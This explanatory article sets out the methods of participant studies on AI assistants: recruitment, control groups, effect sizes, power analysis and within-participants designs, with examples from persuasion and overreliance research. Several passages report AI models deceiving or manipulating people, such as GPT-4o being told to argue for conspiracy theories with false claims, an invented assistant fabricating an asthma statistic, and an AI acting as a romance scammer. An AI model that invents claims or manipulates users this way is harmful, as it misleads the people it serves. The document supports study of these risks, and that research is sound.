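# Cost, statistical power and recruitment limits in studies of people using AI assistants

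## How a study with real participants works

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer typed questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text it receives. People now ask these assistants about health, work and politics, and researchers have begun to measure whether the conversations change users' opinions or lead them to follow bad advice or believe false claims. The main tool is the participant study, an experiment that measures how interacting with an AI system affects real people. A participant study that measures the effect on people's performance of a task, such as writing code, is usually called an uplift study.

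In this invented example, a research team wants to know whether an assistant can persuade people that their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The numbers are fictional, but the procedure is close to that of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which studied 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom.

### From recruitment to debriefing

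The team recruits 400 people through a crowdwork platform, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. Some applicants click through without reading, and every team needs a way to catch them. Hackenburg and colleagues screened applicants with a short writing test. For the first of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recruited 140 students and then dropped 17. Fourteen had missed at least one of three very easy check questions, two had answered too fast to have been paying attention, and one had consulted outside sources.

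Participants then read a consent form describing the study and agree to it. The form cannot disclose everything, because people react differently when they know that a chatbot has instructions to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British participants talk to the same persuasive chatbot. Support for the policy under discussion rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among those who got no warning, but by only 6.3 among those who had first read the chatbot's instructions. Jones and colleagues used a common solution, telling students on the consent form that the study required some deception and promising a full explanation at the end.

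Everyone then rates the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), and a computer randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. Two hundred people chat with an assistant that has hidden instructions to argue for the charge. The other 200 are the control group, used to estimate what would have happened without this treatment. They chat with an assistant about cooking for the same few minutes. The assignment is random because people who would choose to discuss traffic policy with a machine probably differ from people who would not, in age, politics and much else. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and these differences tend to be smaller when the groups are larger.

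The treatment varies from person to person in the chat group. Participants type what they like, and Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* that generative systems produce varied output even for identical input. The team therefore estimates an average over 200 different conversations.

After the chat, everyone rates the statement again. The researchers then debrief the participants, explaining the study's purpose and correcting anything false. The debriefing can itself change beliefs substantially. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued for conspiracy theories, and participants then had a second AI conversation that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, that second conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

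The invented study produces these averages:

| Group | People | First rating | Second rating | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive chat | 200 | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Control (cooking chat) | 200 | 50 | 52 | +2 |

### Reading the result

The control group moved by 2 points without hearing any arguments, perhaps because the first rating made people think about the issue. We therefore can't attribute all 8 points of the other group's change to the chat. The persuasion effect is the average difference in opinion between people whom an AI tried to persuade and the control group, here 58 − 52 = 6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues define it the same way and also adjust for each person's first rating to make the estimate more precise.

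The control task determines what the 6-point difference measures. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), the control group watched a 30-second video on an unrelated subject, so the comparison includes every effect of talking to a chatbot, including its novelty. Having the control group chat about cooking instead removes those effects and isolates the effect of the argument. *DeliberationBench* (2026) assigned a quarter of participants to a control condition. The distinction mattered there because six of the twelve topics concerned how chatbots and people interact, and merely using a chatbot might change someone's views on those topics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave their control group the full persuasive chat without the warning, which isolates the effect of the warning but means that their 12.6 points are a plain before-and-after change.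 Costello and colleagues also had no group that heard no argument, because earlier studies of the same kind had found essentially no change in people who chatted about something else. That is reasonable when beliefs move by 12 or 13 points, but it would be a poor choice for an effect of 2 points.

An effect size can be given in the outcome's own units, like the 6 points here, or in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers scatter around their average. If second ratings in both groups have a standard deviation of 25, about the spread in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, the effect is 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 standard deviations. Researchers like using standard deviations because they can then compare studies with different scales, but the comparison can mislead. Costello and colleagues report a 13.6-point rise in conspiracy belief as 1.19 standard deviations. Rauchfleisch and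 Jungherr's shift is nearly the same on the rating scale, at 12.6 points, but is only about 0.5 standard deviations. Costello's participants had each picked a theory they felt unsure about, so their first ratings bunched in the middle and the standard deviation was small.

Another 400 people would not give exactly 6 points again. The standard error describes how much the estimate would typically vary from one such sample to the next:

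standard error = 25 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2.5 points

95% confidence interval = 6 ± 1.96 × 2.5 = 1.1 to 10.9 points

The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data under a stated procedure. The "95%" describes the procedure. If the team repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With an interval from 1.1 to 10.9, the assistant might be barely persuasive or very persuasive.

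The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant at the usual level. Studies often report this as a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the chat had no effect. Here it is about 0.02, below the conventional threshold of 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the result is due to chance. A study's statistical power is the probability that it reaches significance when an effect of a given size exists.

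A statistically significant effect can be too small to matter. Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of participants, enough to detect that giving the AI personal information about the participant added 0.43 points to its persuasive effect, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. That increase is almost certainly real and too small to worry about. A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent. To claim that, researchers have to state beforehand how small an effect counts as negligible and then show that the interval fits within those bounds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for a label that told people they were talking to an AI. They set the bounds at 3.7 points either way, and their 90% interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08.

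The invented study has a between-participants design, which compares different people. In a within-participants design, each person goes through both conditions in random order, for example a persuasive chat on one topic and a neutral chat on another, and the analysis compares each person's results across the two. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports paired comparisons of this kind between a persuasive and a neutral chatbot, with about 50 people. A within-participants design removes the differences between people, which are usually the largest source of scatter. Its drawback is carry-over, because the first chat's persuasion can't be undone before the second condition begins, and a participant who has noticed one chatbot arguing a case may be on guard with the next.

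### When the outcome is overreliance or deception

Persuasion as measured so far does not take into account whether the assistant's claims are true. Whether a city should charge drivers has no correct answer, and an assistant that shifted people's views by 6 points with sound arguments has not obviously wronged them. Studies of overreliance and deception need to include something the researchers know to be false.

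Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. To measure it, the team gives the same 400 people a physics puzzle with two possible answers. In each group of 200, 120 get it right at first. The assistant then argues for the wrong answer with the chat group, while the control group talks about cooking, and everyone answers again. In the chat group, 48 of the 120 switch to the wrong answer, and the 80 who were already wrong keep their answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the switch fraction, which counts only people who changed their answer to match the AI's. Here it is 48 of 120, or 40%. Counting everyone who ends up agreeing with the assistant would give 128 of 200, or 64%, but the paper objects to simple agreement because it includes people who were already wrong before the advice,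 80 in this case. In the control group, 12 of 120 also switch without being given the advice, so the advice accounts for 30 percentage points.

When answers are on a continuous scale, studies usually measure the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses 40, is advised 80 and settles on 60 has a weight of 0.5.

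In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants worked through problems with an AI that was right either 71% or 64% of the time. The analysis covered the cases where their first decision differed from the AI's. Over-reliance was the share of wrong recommendations that participants switched to, and under-reliance was the share of right ones that they did not switch to. Both measures are needed because a person who ignores all of the AI's advice scores zero on over-reliance without showing good judgement. The ideal is a low score on both, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

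People seem to learn which assistants to rely on only if they get feedback. Jones and colleagues gave participants an assistant that argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of a run of conversations. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation came to rely on the consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and on the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Among participants without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant was persuasive 48% of the time and the consistently correct one 38%. These figures don't strictly measure overreliance, because in the test conversation the assistant argued for the truth with some participants and for a falsehood with others. They do show that participants without feedback failed to discount the assistant's bad record, which they had no means of checking.

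All these measures record what people do, not whether they feel trust. Someone may distrust an assistant and still take its answer to save time. The measures also depend on a clear moment of decision, which an open-ended chat may not have. When a user asks for a report, keeps a third of the draft and rewrites the rest, there is no single act of acceptance to count, so Ibrahim and colleagues would compare the text before and after the user's edits.

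Researchers can measure deception in two ways, which can give different results. False belief is how many people believe something false after the chat, compared with the control group. Failure to notice is how many people miss a lie when researchers ask about it. Suppose the assistant, while arguing for the traffic charge, invents the claim that a nearby city's charge halved its asthma cases. Afterwards, 100 of the 200 people in the chat group believe this, compared with 30 of the 200 in the control group, a deception effect of 35 percentage points. When asked whether the assistant said anything untrue, 140 people in the chat group fail to mention the asthma claim, including all 100 who believe it. The other 40 didn't believe the claim but didn't notice the lie either. The persuasion effect is still 6 points, and would be the same if the claim had been true.

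Asking participants about a lie also reveals that there may have been one. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested AI in the role of a romance scammer over seven days. In that study, 20 of 22 participants correctly identified which of their two chat partners was an AI, but only after the researchers had told them that one was.

Researchers have to check an assistant's claims to know whether it misled people or simply convinced them. Costello and colleagues instructed an ordinary version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised belief in them by 11.9 points. When the model was also told to use only accurate arguments, the increase was 4.6 points. When it argued against the theories, the accuracy instruction made little difference (belief fell by 12.9 points without it and 11.0 with it). Most of the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories therefore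 seems to have come from being free to make false claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues found nothing similar for political opinions. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it detectably more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Both results may be right, since there are usually true arguments for a policy but few for a conspiracy theory. The 4.6 points that remained under the accuracy rule make deception hard to define neatly, because those people moved towards mostly false beliefs after hearing mostly true claims. They were deceived if deception means being led to a false belief, but most of them probably were not if it means being told lies.

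### What tests without people leave out

A cheaper way to examine an assistant is a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which researchers score a model without any human user. A benchmark could establish how often the assistant makes false claims about traffic charges, but it could not produce the 6 points or the 48 people who switched. Because of this gap, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* for "human interaction evaluations", which they define as assessments of the process or the outcome of a person using a model. They consider a test static even if people write its questions and grade its answers, and interactive when people are its subjects.

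Ibrahim and colleagues argue that benchmarks differ from real use in three ways. First, people and models working together do not perform as the model's solo score predicts. Earlier work that they cite found that better results without interaction did not always carry over to interaction. Second, the tasks in benchmarks differ from what users ask for. Third, many harms are effects on the user, which scoring the model's text cannot measure. They also recognise that benchmarks can overstate harm, since a model that produces falsehoods on a benchmark may do little damage if users consistently spot and reject them.

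The invented study illustrates these gaps. One participant drives her father to a hospital in the centre every week and asks what the charge would cost her, a question that no benchmark contains. Another thinks "charge" means a fine and spends half the chat arguing about a fine the assistant never proposed. A third rates the idea at 70 after the chat but is back to 50 by the following month. Such fading is common. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

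A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer or converse as a human participant would. It can partly replace a real participant, since it can generate questions and a second rating. How closely its answers match those of real people has to be measured. However, its questions do not come from anyone's daily life, and its second rating cannot show a change of mind because nobody held the first opinion.

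Participant studies are artificial too. Researchers usually choose the topic, and participants take part because they are paid. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of chat and note that in a real campaign people could ignore the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Ibrahim and colleagues have good grounds for proposing interactive studies to complement benchmarks and to check whether a benchmark measures what it should. Given these artificial conditions, they have weaker grounds for expecting the results to carry over to ordinary life. Most of the 21 existing studies they reviewed had tested a single model or a single type of task.

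A study large enough to measure an effect of a few points precisely is expensive and slow, and it can include only the people researchers manage to recruit. Companies may also replace the model before the results appear. Small studies are quicker and cheaper, but they tend to miss real effects or exaggerate them.

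## How many participants an effect requires

The traffic-charge study estimated a persuasion effect of 6 points with 200 people in each group, and the team was a little lucky to get a significant result. If the true effect is exactly 6 points and the standard error is 2.5, only about two in three studies of this size would reach significance, and the rest would report no detectable effect. Researchers can calculate this chance before they recruit anyone with a power analysis, which requires guesses at the size of the effect and the scatter in the data.

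### Deriving the sample size

If the team ran the same study many times, the estimates would form a bell curve around the true effect. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, so for 80% of the estimates to be significant, the true effect must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

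With n people in each group, the standard error is SD × √(2/n), where SD is the standard deviation of individual answers. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 × SD × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect²

With the standard deviation of 25 points from the traffic study, this comes to 9,800 divided by the square of the effect.

| True effect (points) | In standard deviations | People per group | People in total |
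| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.40 | 98 | 196 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 272 | 544 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1,089 | 2,178 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 9,800 | 19,600 |
| 0.43 | 0.017 | about 53,000 | about 106,000 |

Because the formula squares the effect, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. Findings from Hackenburg and colleagues give examples for the table's rows. Their most persuasive prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, and a study of a few hundred people could detect that. Talking to GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and detecting that difference takes about two thousand people. They also estimated that a model trained with ten times the computing power would gain 1.59 points, which takes nearly eight thousand people to detect. The last row is the effect they found for personalisation. Their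 confidence interval for it was narrower than 53,000 people per group would give at this standard deviation, probably because adjusting for people's first ratings removed much of the scatter.

The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a study of a given size would detect with a chosen power. At the usual power of 80%, it is 2.8 standard errors. For the traffic study this is 7 points, so the study was slightly too small to have 80% power to detect the effect it found.

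The 5% and 80% are conventions. *Argus* (Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues, 2020) traces the 80% to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who proposed it for researchers with no better basis for choosing. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more people. Halving the sample lowers the power from 80% to about 50%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of all people prefer one of two chat systems. A sample of 100 people would reveal that preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 only about 30% of the time.

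The hard part is choosing the effect to put into the formula. As Wang and colleagues point out, researchers need an estimate of the effect to set the sample size, but they run the experiment to discover that effect. A small pilot study is a poor guide, since a large effect among a few people may be mostly noise. Some researchers instead calculate two sample sizes, one for the largest effect they can reasonably hope for and one for the smallest that would matter in practice. In the traffic study these effects might be 10 points and 3 points, which would require 98 and 1,089 people per group. That range is wide, but the team then knows which effects are too small to detect on its budget.

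The standard deviation is a guess too. If it turns out to be 30 points instead of 25, detecting a 3-point effect requires 1,568 people per group. Teams also have to recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. Jones and colleagues dropped 17 of 140 students from their first experiment, and at that rate a team has to recruit about 1,240 people per group to keep 1,089.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Overreliance is usually a percentage of people. The scatter then follows from the percentages themselves, and the formula becomes:

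n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose that 30% of people switch to an assistant's wrong answer, and a team wants to know whether a warning label lowers this to 25%. The team would need 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05², or about 1,250, people per group who started with the right answer, since only they could switch to a wrong one. In the physics puzzle of the invented study, only 60% of participants started with the right answer, so the team would need to recruit nearly 2,100 people per group.

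A study large enough to show that overreliance exists can still be much too small to show whether a remedy helps. In the invented study, 40% of people switched after hearing the assistant's argument and 10% switched without it. About 30 eligible people per group would be enough to detect that gap.

### Comparing two effects

Researchers often want to know whether one effect is larger than another, for example whether the assistant persuades people under 40 more than people over 40. Each effect is a difference between two averages, so this comparison involves four averages, each with its own sampling error.

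Detecting an overall effect of 3 points requires 2,178 people. If half of them are under 40, each age group contains half the sample, so the variance (the square of the standard error) of each group's effect is twice that of the overall effect. Subtracting one group's effect from the other adds their variances, so the variance of the difference is four times that of the overall effect. Detecting a 3-point difference between the two groups' effects therefore requires four times as many people, or about 8,700.

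Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes an age difference as large as the overall effect, something like 4.5 points for the young and 1.5 for the old. If the difference is only half as large as the overall effect (3.75 points against 2.25), the sample has to grow by another factor of four, to sixteen times the original number, or nearly 35,000 people.

Testing each age group separately can make it look as if the assistant persuaded the young but not the old, even when it persuaded both equally well. Suppose that the original 2,178 people are evenly split by age and the effect is exactly 3 points in both halves. Each half then has a power of about 50%, so in about half of all such studies, one age group would show a significant effect and the other would not.

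To find out which of two models is more persuasive, a team can randomly assign people to one model or the other and compare their opinions afterwards, without a control group. The fourfold rule does not apply to this comparison, which requires the number of people given in the table. But good models tend to differ only slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 11.76 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 10.51 for GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model. At a standard deviation of 25, detecting a gap of 1.25 points requires more than 6,000 people per model.

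### Many answers from few people

Recruitment is expensive, so researchers often ask each participant for many answers. Fifty people who each decide 20 times whether to accept an assistant's advice produce 1,000 decisions. These contain less information than one decision from each of 1,000 people, because someone who trusts the assistant on one question will probably trust it on the next.

The design effect is the factor by which repeated answers from the same people reduce the information in a sample. It depends on the number of answers per person, m, and on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. When the ICC is 0, two answers from one person are no more alike than answers from two different people, and when it is 1, each person always gives the same answer, so asking again adds no information.

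design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 20 decisions per person and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 1,000 decisions therefore provide as much information as about 208 independent ones (1,000 / 4.8). The next table shows the same 1,000 decisions divided among different numbers of people.

| People | Decisions each | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
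| 50 | 20 | 4.8 | 208 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 250 | 4 | 1.6 | 625 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Each additional question adds less information than the one before. However many decisions the 50 people make, they can't provide more information than 250 independent decisions would (50 divided by the ICC), so past a certain point the only way to learn more is to recruit more people.

Suppose that 25 of the 50 people see a warning label and 25 do not. An analyst who treats the 500 decisions in each group as independent would expect to detect a fall in overreliance from 33% to 25%. But each group's data are equivalent to only 104 independent decisions, so the fall would have to be from about 43% to 25%. The analyst would also underestimate the standard error by a factor of 2.2, so a label with no effect would appear to have a significant one about 37% of the time, instead of 5%.

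This arithmetic assumes that each person stays in one condition. In a within-participants design, most of this loss disappears.

Card and colleagues estimated statistical power in studies where people rate computer-generated text. They surveyed papers from the 2019 meeting of EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, and simulated the usual designs with realistic variation between raters and between texts. Under typical conditions, the most common design, with three raters and 100 texts, lacked the power to detect a difference between two systems smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. These raters judge text and are not themselves the subject of the study, but a power calculation for studies of people using AI assistants will also overestimate power if it treats all participants as identical. Researchers often cannot account for this variation using published work, because many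 papers omit the necessary information. In the survey, 34% of experiments did not report the number of ratings per text, and 28% did not report the number of raters.

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of making models better at inferring what a user thinks and feels. They assigned each of 100 participants to one of two families of models and had them rank the replies of several model variants in three rounds of conversation. They conclude that the gains are often too subtle for users to notice. If about 50 people ranked each family and the ICC was 0.2, the roughly 150 rankings per family were worth about 107 independent ones. A study of that size can reliably detect a preference between two variants if the split is about 64 to 36. It would usually miss a split of 55 to 45, which might matter a great deal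 to a company with millions of users.

### Few topics, prompts or models

Adding participants makes an estimate more precise only for the topics, prompts and models in the study. The traffic study covered only one topic, a traffic charge. With a million participants, it would have measured the assistant's persuasive effect on that topic almost perfectly, but it would not have shown how persuasive the assistant is about housing or immigration.

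We can calculate the uncertainty in the same way as for people. Suppose the true effect varies across topics with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average over four randomly chosen topics will typically differ from the average over all topics by 4 / √4 = 2 points. For a claim about political topics in general, the 95% confidence interval extends at least 3.9 points either way, no matter how many people take part. With 707 topics, the typical error falls to 0.15 points. In practice, researchers pick topics because they are current or convenient, so the real error may be larger.

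Effects also vary with the model and the prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI had added after the initial stage. The August 2024 version shifted opinions by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. A precise estimate from only one version would have been misleading as an estimate for GPT-4o in general. Telling the model to rely on information made it 2.29 points more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible, while some other strategies, such as appealing to people's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction.

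Even a very large study can have a small sample of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompting strategies that led models to make more factual claims were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76. The 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, which is almost the whole range from no relationship to a perfect one. The study had tens of thousands of participants, but this correlation was calculated across only eight strategies. The relationship between size and persuasiveness has the same weakness among models that companies had trained by their own undisclosed methods. The estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing power was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The study included only a handful of these models, and they differed in much besides size.

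### How large studies are in practice

Few researchers in human–computer interaction seem to do these calculations. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) reports that Eiselmayer and co-authors found a power analysis in only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI, the field's main conference. Ortloff and co-authors had earlier reviewed work on security tools for software developers and found one in 5 of 54 papers. Twenty of the quantitative studies in that review gave enough information to work out their power. All 20 were too small to detect what Cohen's widely used guideline calls a small effect (0.2 standard deviations), and 11 were too small even for a large one (0.8). On the traffic study's scale, these effects would be 5 and 20 points.

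A paper without a power analysis may still have had enough participants, so sample sizes are better evidence. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, reviewed all 465 papers from the 2014 conference and found 560 user studies that reported their sample sizes. These ranged from 1 to 916,000, with a median of 18. The most common size was 12, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30 participants. Wang and colleagues mention twelve as a rule of thumb, and many researchers may have followed it.

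Some of those studies were small for good reason. Caine classed 44% of the studies as qualitative, such as interviews. The power formula does not cover these, and a handful of people can reveal the most obvious faults in a design. Caine also argues that no threshold makes a sample valid, since each additional participant adds some value. But the experiments were small too. In-person experiments that compared different groups of people averaged 26 participants. With 13 per group, the minimum detectable effect on the traffic study's scale is about 27 points, more than twice the largest persuasion effect that Hackenburg and colleagues reported for any model. Online experiments of the same type averaged 236 participants, which lowers the minimum detectable effect to about 9 points.

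Caine gives a power of 0.49 for detecting a large effect in a within-participants experiment with 17 people, the average sample size for in-person studies of that kind. But under the usual formula for paired comparisons, 0.49 is the power to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, which is a medium effect by Cohen's guideline. The power to detect a large effect, 0.8 standard deviations, would be about 0.87. The typical within-participants study was therefore probably adequate for large effects but too small for medium ones.

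These papers predate ChatGPT, and uplift studies of AI systems have been larger. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. The sample is informal, since the researchers found many of the experts through other experts, but it includes three studies whose teams did not expect to publish them.

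With 55 people in each of two groups, a study has 80% power to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, or an increase in success on a task from 25% to 50%. That may be enough for a company that wants to know whether its assistant transforms a job. It is less adequate for testing whether an AI system helps people do something dangerous, as seven of the 16 studies did, because an increase from 25% to 35% could matter and a study with 110 participants would usually fail to detect it. The experts who spoke to Paskov and colleagues mostly described difficulties with defining the treatment, keeping the groups separate and generalising the results, and hardly mentioned statistical estimation. They may have judged those difficulties to be more serious, or they may have thought less about power.

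The study by Hackenburg and colleagues was much larger, with more than 91,000 conversations. In three experiments, British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The models ranged from a small open one with half a billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) to the most advanced commercial systems of May 2025. A computer randomly assigned the persuasion strategy. Conversations lasted two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

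The journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the same total of 76,977 participants, so some of them must have had more than one conversation. At an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.2, two conversations with the same person provide as much information as about 1.7 independent conversations (2 / 1.2).

The number of questions that share the sample limits the study's precision. Divided evenly, 76,977 participants give about 4,050 per model, enough to detect a difference of 1.6 points between two models at a standard deviation of 25. Dividing them again by strategy leaves about 500 per combination and raises the minimum detectable difference to 4.4 points. A single issue would have about 109 people, almost exactly the median sample of the uplift studies.

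## Designs that get more information from each participant

Most of the variation in ratings in the traffic study is unrelated to the assistant. Many drivers dislike the charge both before and after the chat, and many cyclists like it both times. If a team can predict part of each person's second rating, it can remove that part from the data and get the same precision from fewer people.

### Asking the question before the chat

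The best predictor is usually the person's own first rating. Let r be the correlation between the two ratings, which is 0 if the first is no help in predicting the second and 1 if it predicts the second perfectly. Adjusting for the first rating removes a share r² of the variance and leaves 1 − r². The required sample is proportional to the variance, so:

n per group with adjustment = n per group without adjustment × (1 − r²)

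For a 3-point effect and a standard deviation of 25, this gives:

| r | Variance left | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1,089 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 991 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 817 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 555 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 392 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 207 |

With r = 0.8, the traffic study's standard error would fall from 2.5 points to 1.5, and its confidence interval would narrow from 1.1–10.9 to 3.1–8.9.

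Adjustment also corrects for chance imbalances between randomly assigned groups. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had about 500 people per group, yet their control group started out 2 points more favourable than one of the other groups (51.3 against 49.3). An imbalance of that size could seriously distort an unadjusted estimate of a 3-point effect.

Researchers make the adjustment with a regression, which estimates how strongly the first rating predicts the second. Subtracting each person's first rating from their second is cruder and leaves 2(1 − r) of the variance. At r = 0.8, subtraction is nearly as efficient as regression (436 people per group). At r = 0.5 it is no more precise than ignoring the first rating, and below 0.5 it is less precise.

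Asking the outcome question twice may change people's answers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs in six studies and found that measuring outcomes repeatedly tended to give the same results with more precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this on a larger scale by giving 13,163 American adults six well-known survey experiments and randomly varying whether they answered the outcome question once or twice. In the three experiments that compared separate groups, asking twice cut the standard error by 31% to 48%, about what the formula gives for r between 0.7 and 0.85. But across all six experiments, asking twice shrank the effects by an average of 20%, perhaps because people like to seem consistent.

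An effect that is 20% smaller takes 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many people to detect. At r = 0.8 the team would then need about 613 people per group, still far fewer than 1,089. At r = 0.6 the gain and the loss cancel out, and below that asking the first question reduces power. The estimate also stays 20% too low however many people take part. Putting more survey questions between the two ratings did not help. The treatments in these experiments were very short texts, so the shrinkage after a nine-minute chat could differ.

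A low r is likely when people have no settled opinion and answer almost at random the first time. In studies of overreliance, r can be zero because the switch fraction counts only people who started with the right answer. Their first answers are all the same, so they can't be used to predict who will switch. The team would have to adjust for something else, such as how often each person followed bad advice on practice questions. In uplift studies, doing the task beforehand may teach people how to do it.

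*Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gains hold only if the design loses no participants. At r = 0.3 it reduces the required sample by only 9%, and a longer survey could easily drive away that many people.

Asking each participant more questions after the chat can also reduce the number of people needed. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) derives the trade-off between asking more questions and recruiting more people. The gain from each new question depends on how reliable the existing ones are. If 40% of the variance in a single rating is noise from careless or hasty answers, averaging three similar ratings cuts that noise to a third and lowers the required sample from 1,089 people per group to about 799. The sample cannot fall below 653 per group, however many ratings are averaged, because the remaining variance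 comes from real differences of opinion.

### Giving each person several conditions

A within-participants design needs even fewer people, because a driver's dislike of the charge lowers both of their ratings equally and drops out of the difference. Detecting a 3-point effect takes 2,178 people split between two groups. If everyone goes through both conditions, it takes 2,178 × (1 − r)/2, where r is now the correlation between a person's answers in the two conditions. That is 218 people at r = 0.8 and 545 at r = 0.5. Even at r = 0 the number halves, because each person supplies data for both conditions.

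Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed a survey in which 453 people rated spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. The standard error was 0.070 on a three-point scale using only the first answers, and 0.033 using both. Matching that precision with first answers alone would have required roughly 2,000 people. Most studies gain less. Across 30 outcomes from published studies, Liu and Zhang found a median of 0.27 for a measure close to r. With r at that value, the traffic team would need about 795 people.

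Carry-over can undermine these savings by biasing the estimate. Suppose the persuasive chat moves people by 6 points, and 4 of those points remain when they go on to the cooking chat. The first round correctly shows a difference of 6 points. In the second round, people in the cooking condition are still 4 points too favourable, so the difference is only 2. The average of the two rounds is 4 points, which is too low by half the carry-over. Carry-over causes no bias if it is the same on average in both orders, but that is unlikely with a persuasive chat and a cooking chat.

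Researchers often combine the rounds if a test finds no carry-over, which Liu and Zhang show is a poor safeguard. With 453 people, the welfare survey could reliably detect a treatment effect as small as 0.20 scale points, but a carry-over difference only if it was at least 0.34. When Liu and Zhang added an artificial carry-over of 0.20 to the data, the test missed it. They calculated that, in this survey, the two-step procedure's 95% intervals would contain the true effect 92% of the time without carry-over and as little as 43% of the time with it.

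They recommend arguing beforehand that carry-over will be equal, then reporting how unequal it would have to be to overturn the result. In the eight papers they examined this way, the estimated imbalance averaged about 0.35 times the effect, and it would have had to be about 1.17 times the effect to remove significance. Carry-over may therefore have distorted the size of those effects, but it probably did not create them.

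A persuasion study can reduce carry-over by using a new topic for each chat. Randomizing the order of the conditions spreads fatigue evenly across them. However, tired people may type less and give the assistant fewer chances to persuade them, which would shrink the effect in later rounds.

Repetition may also help participants guess the hypothesis. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experiments by Mummolo and Peterson in which telling people the researchers' hypothesis hardly changed the results. This is less reassuring for studies of persuasive chatbots than for ordinary surveys, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved the shift in opinion by showing people the chatbot's instructions. *Evaluating Methods for Examining the Relative Persuasiveness of Policy Arguments* reports two survey experiments in which repetition enlarged effects rather than shrinking them, apparently because people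 welcomed the chance to revise their answers.

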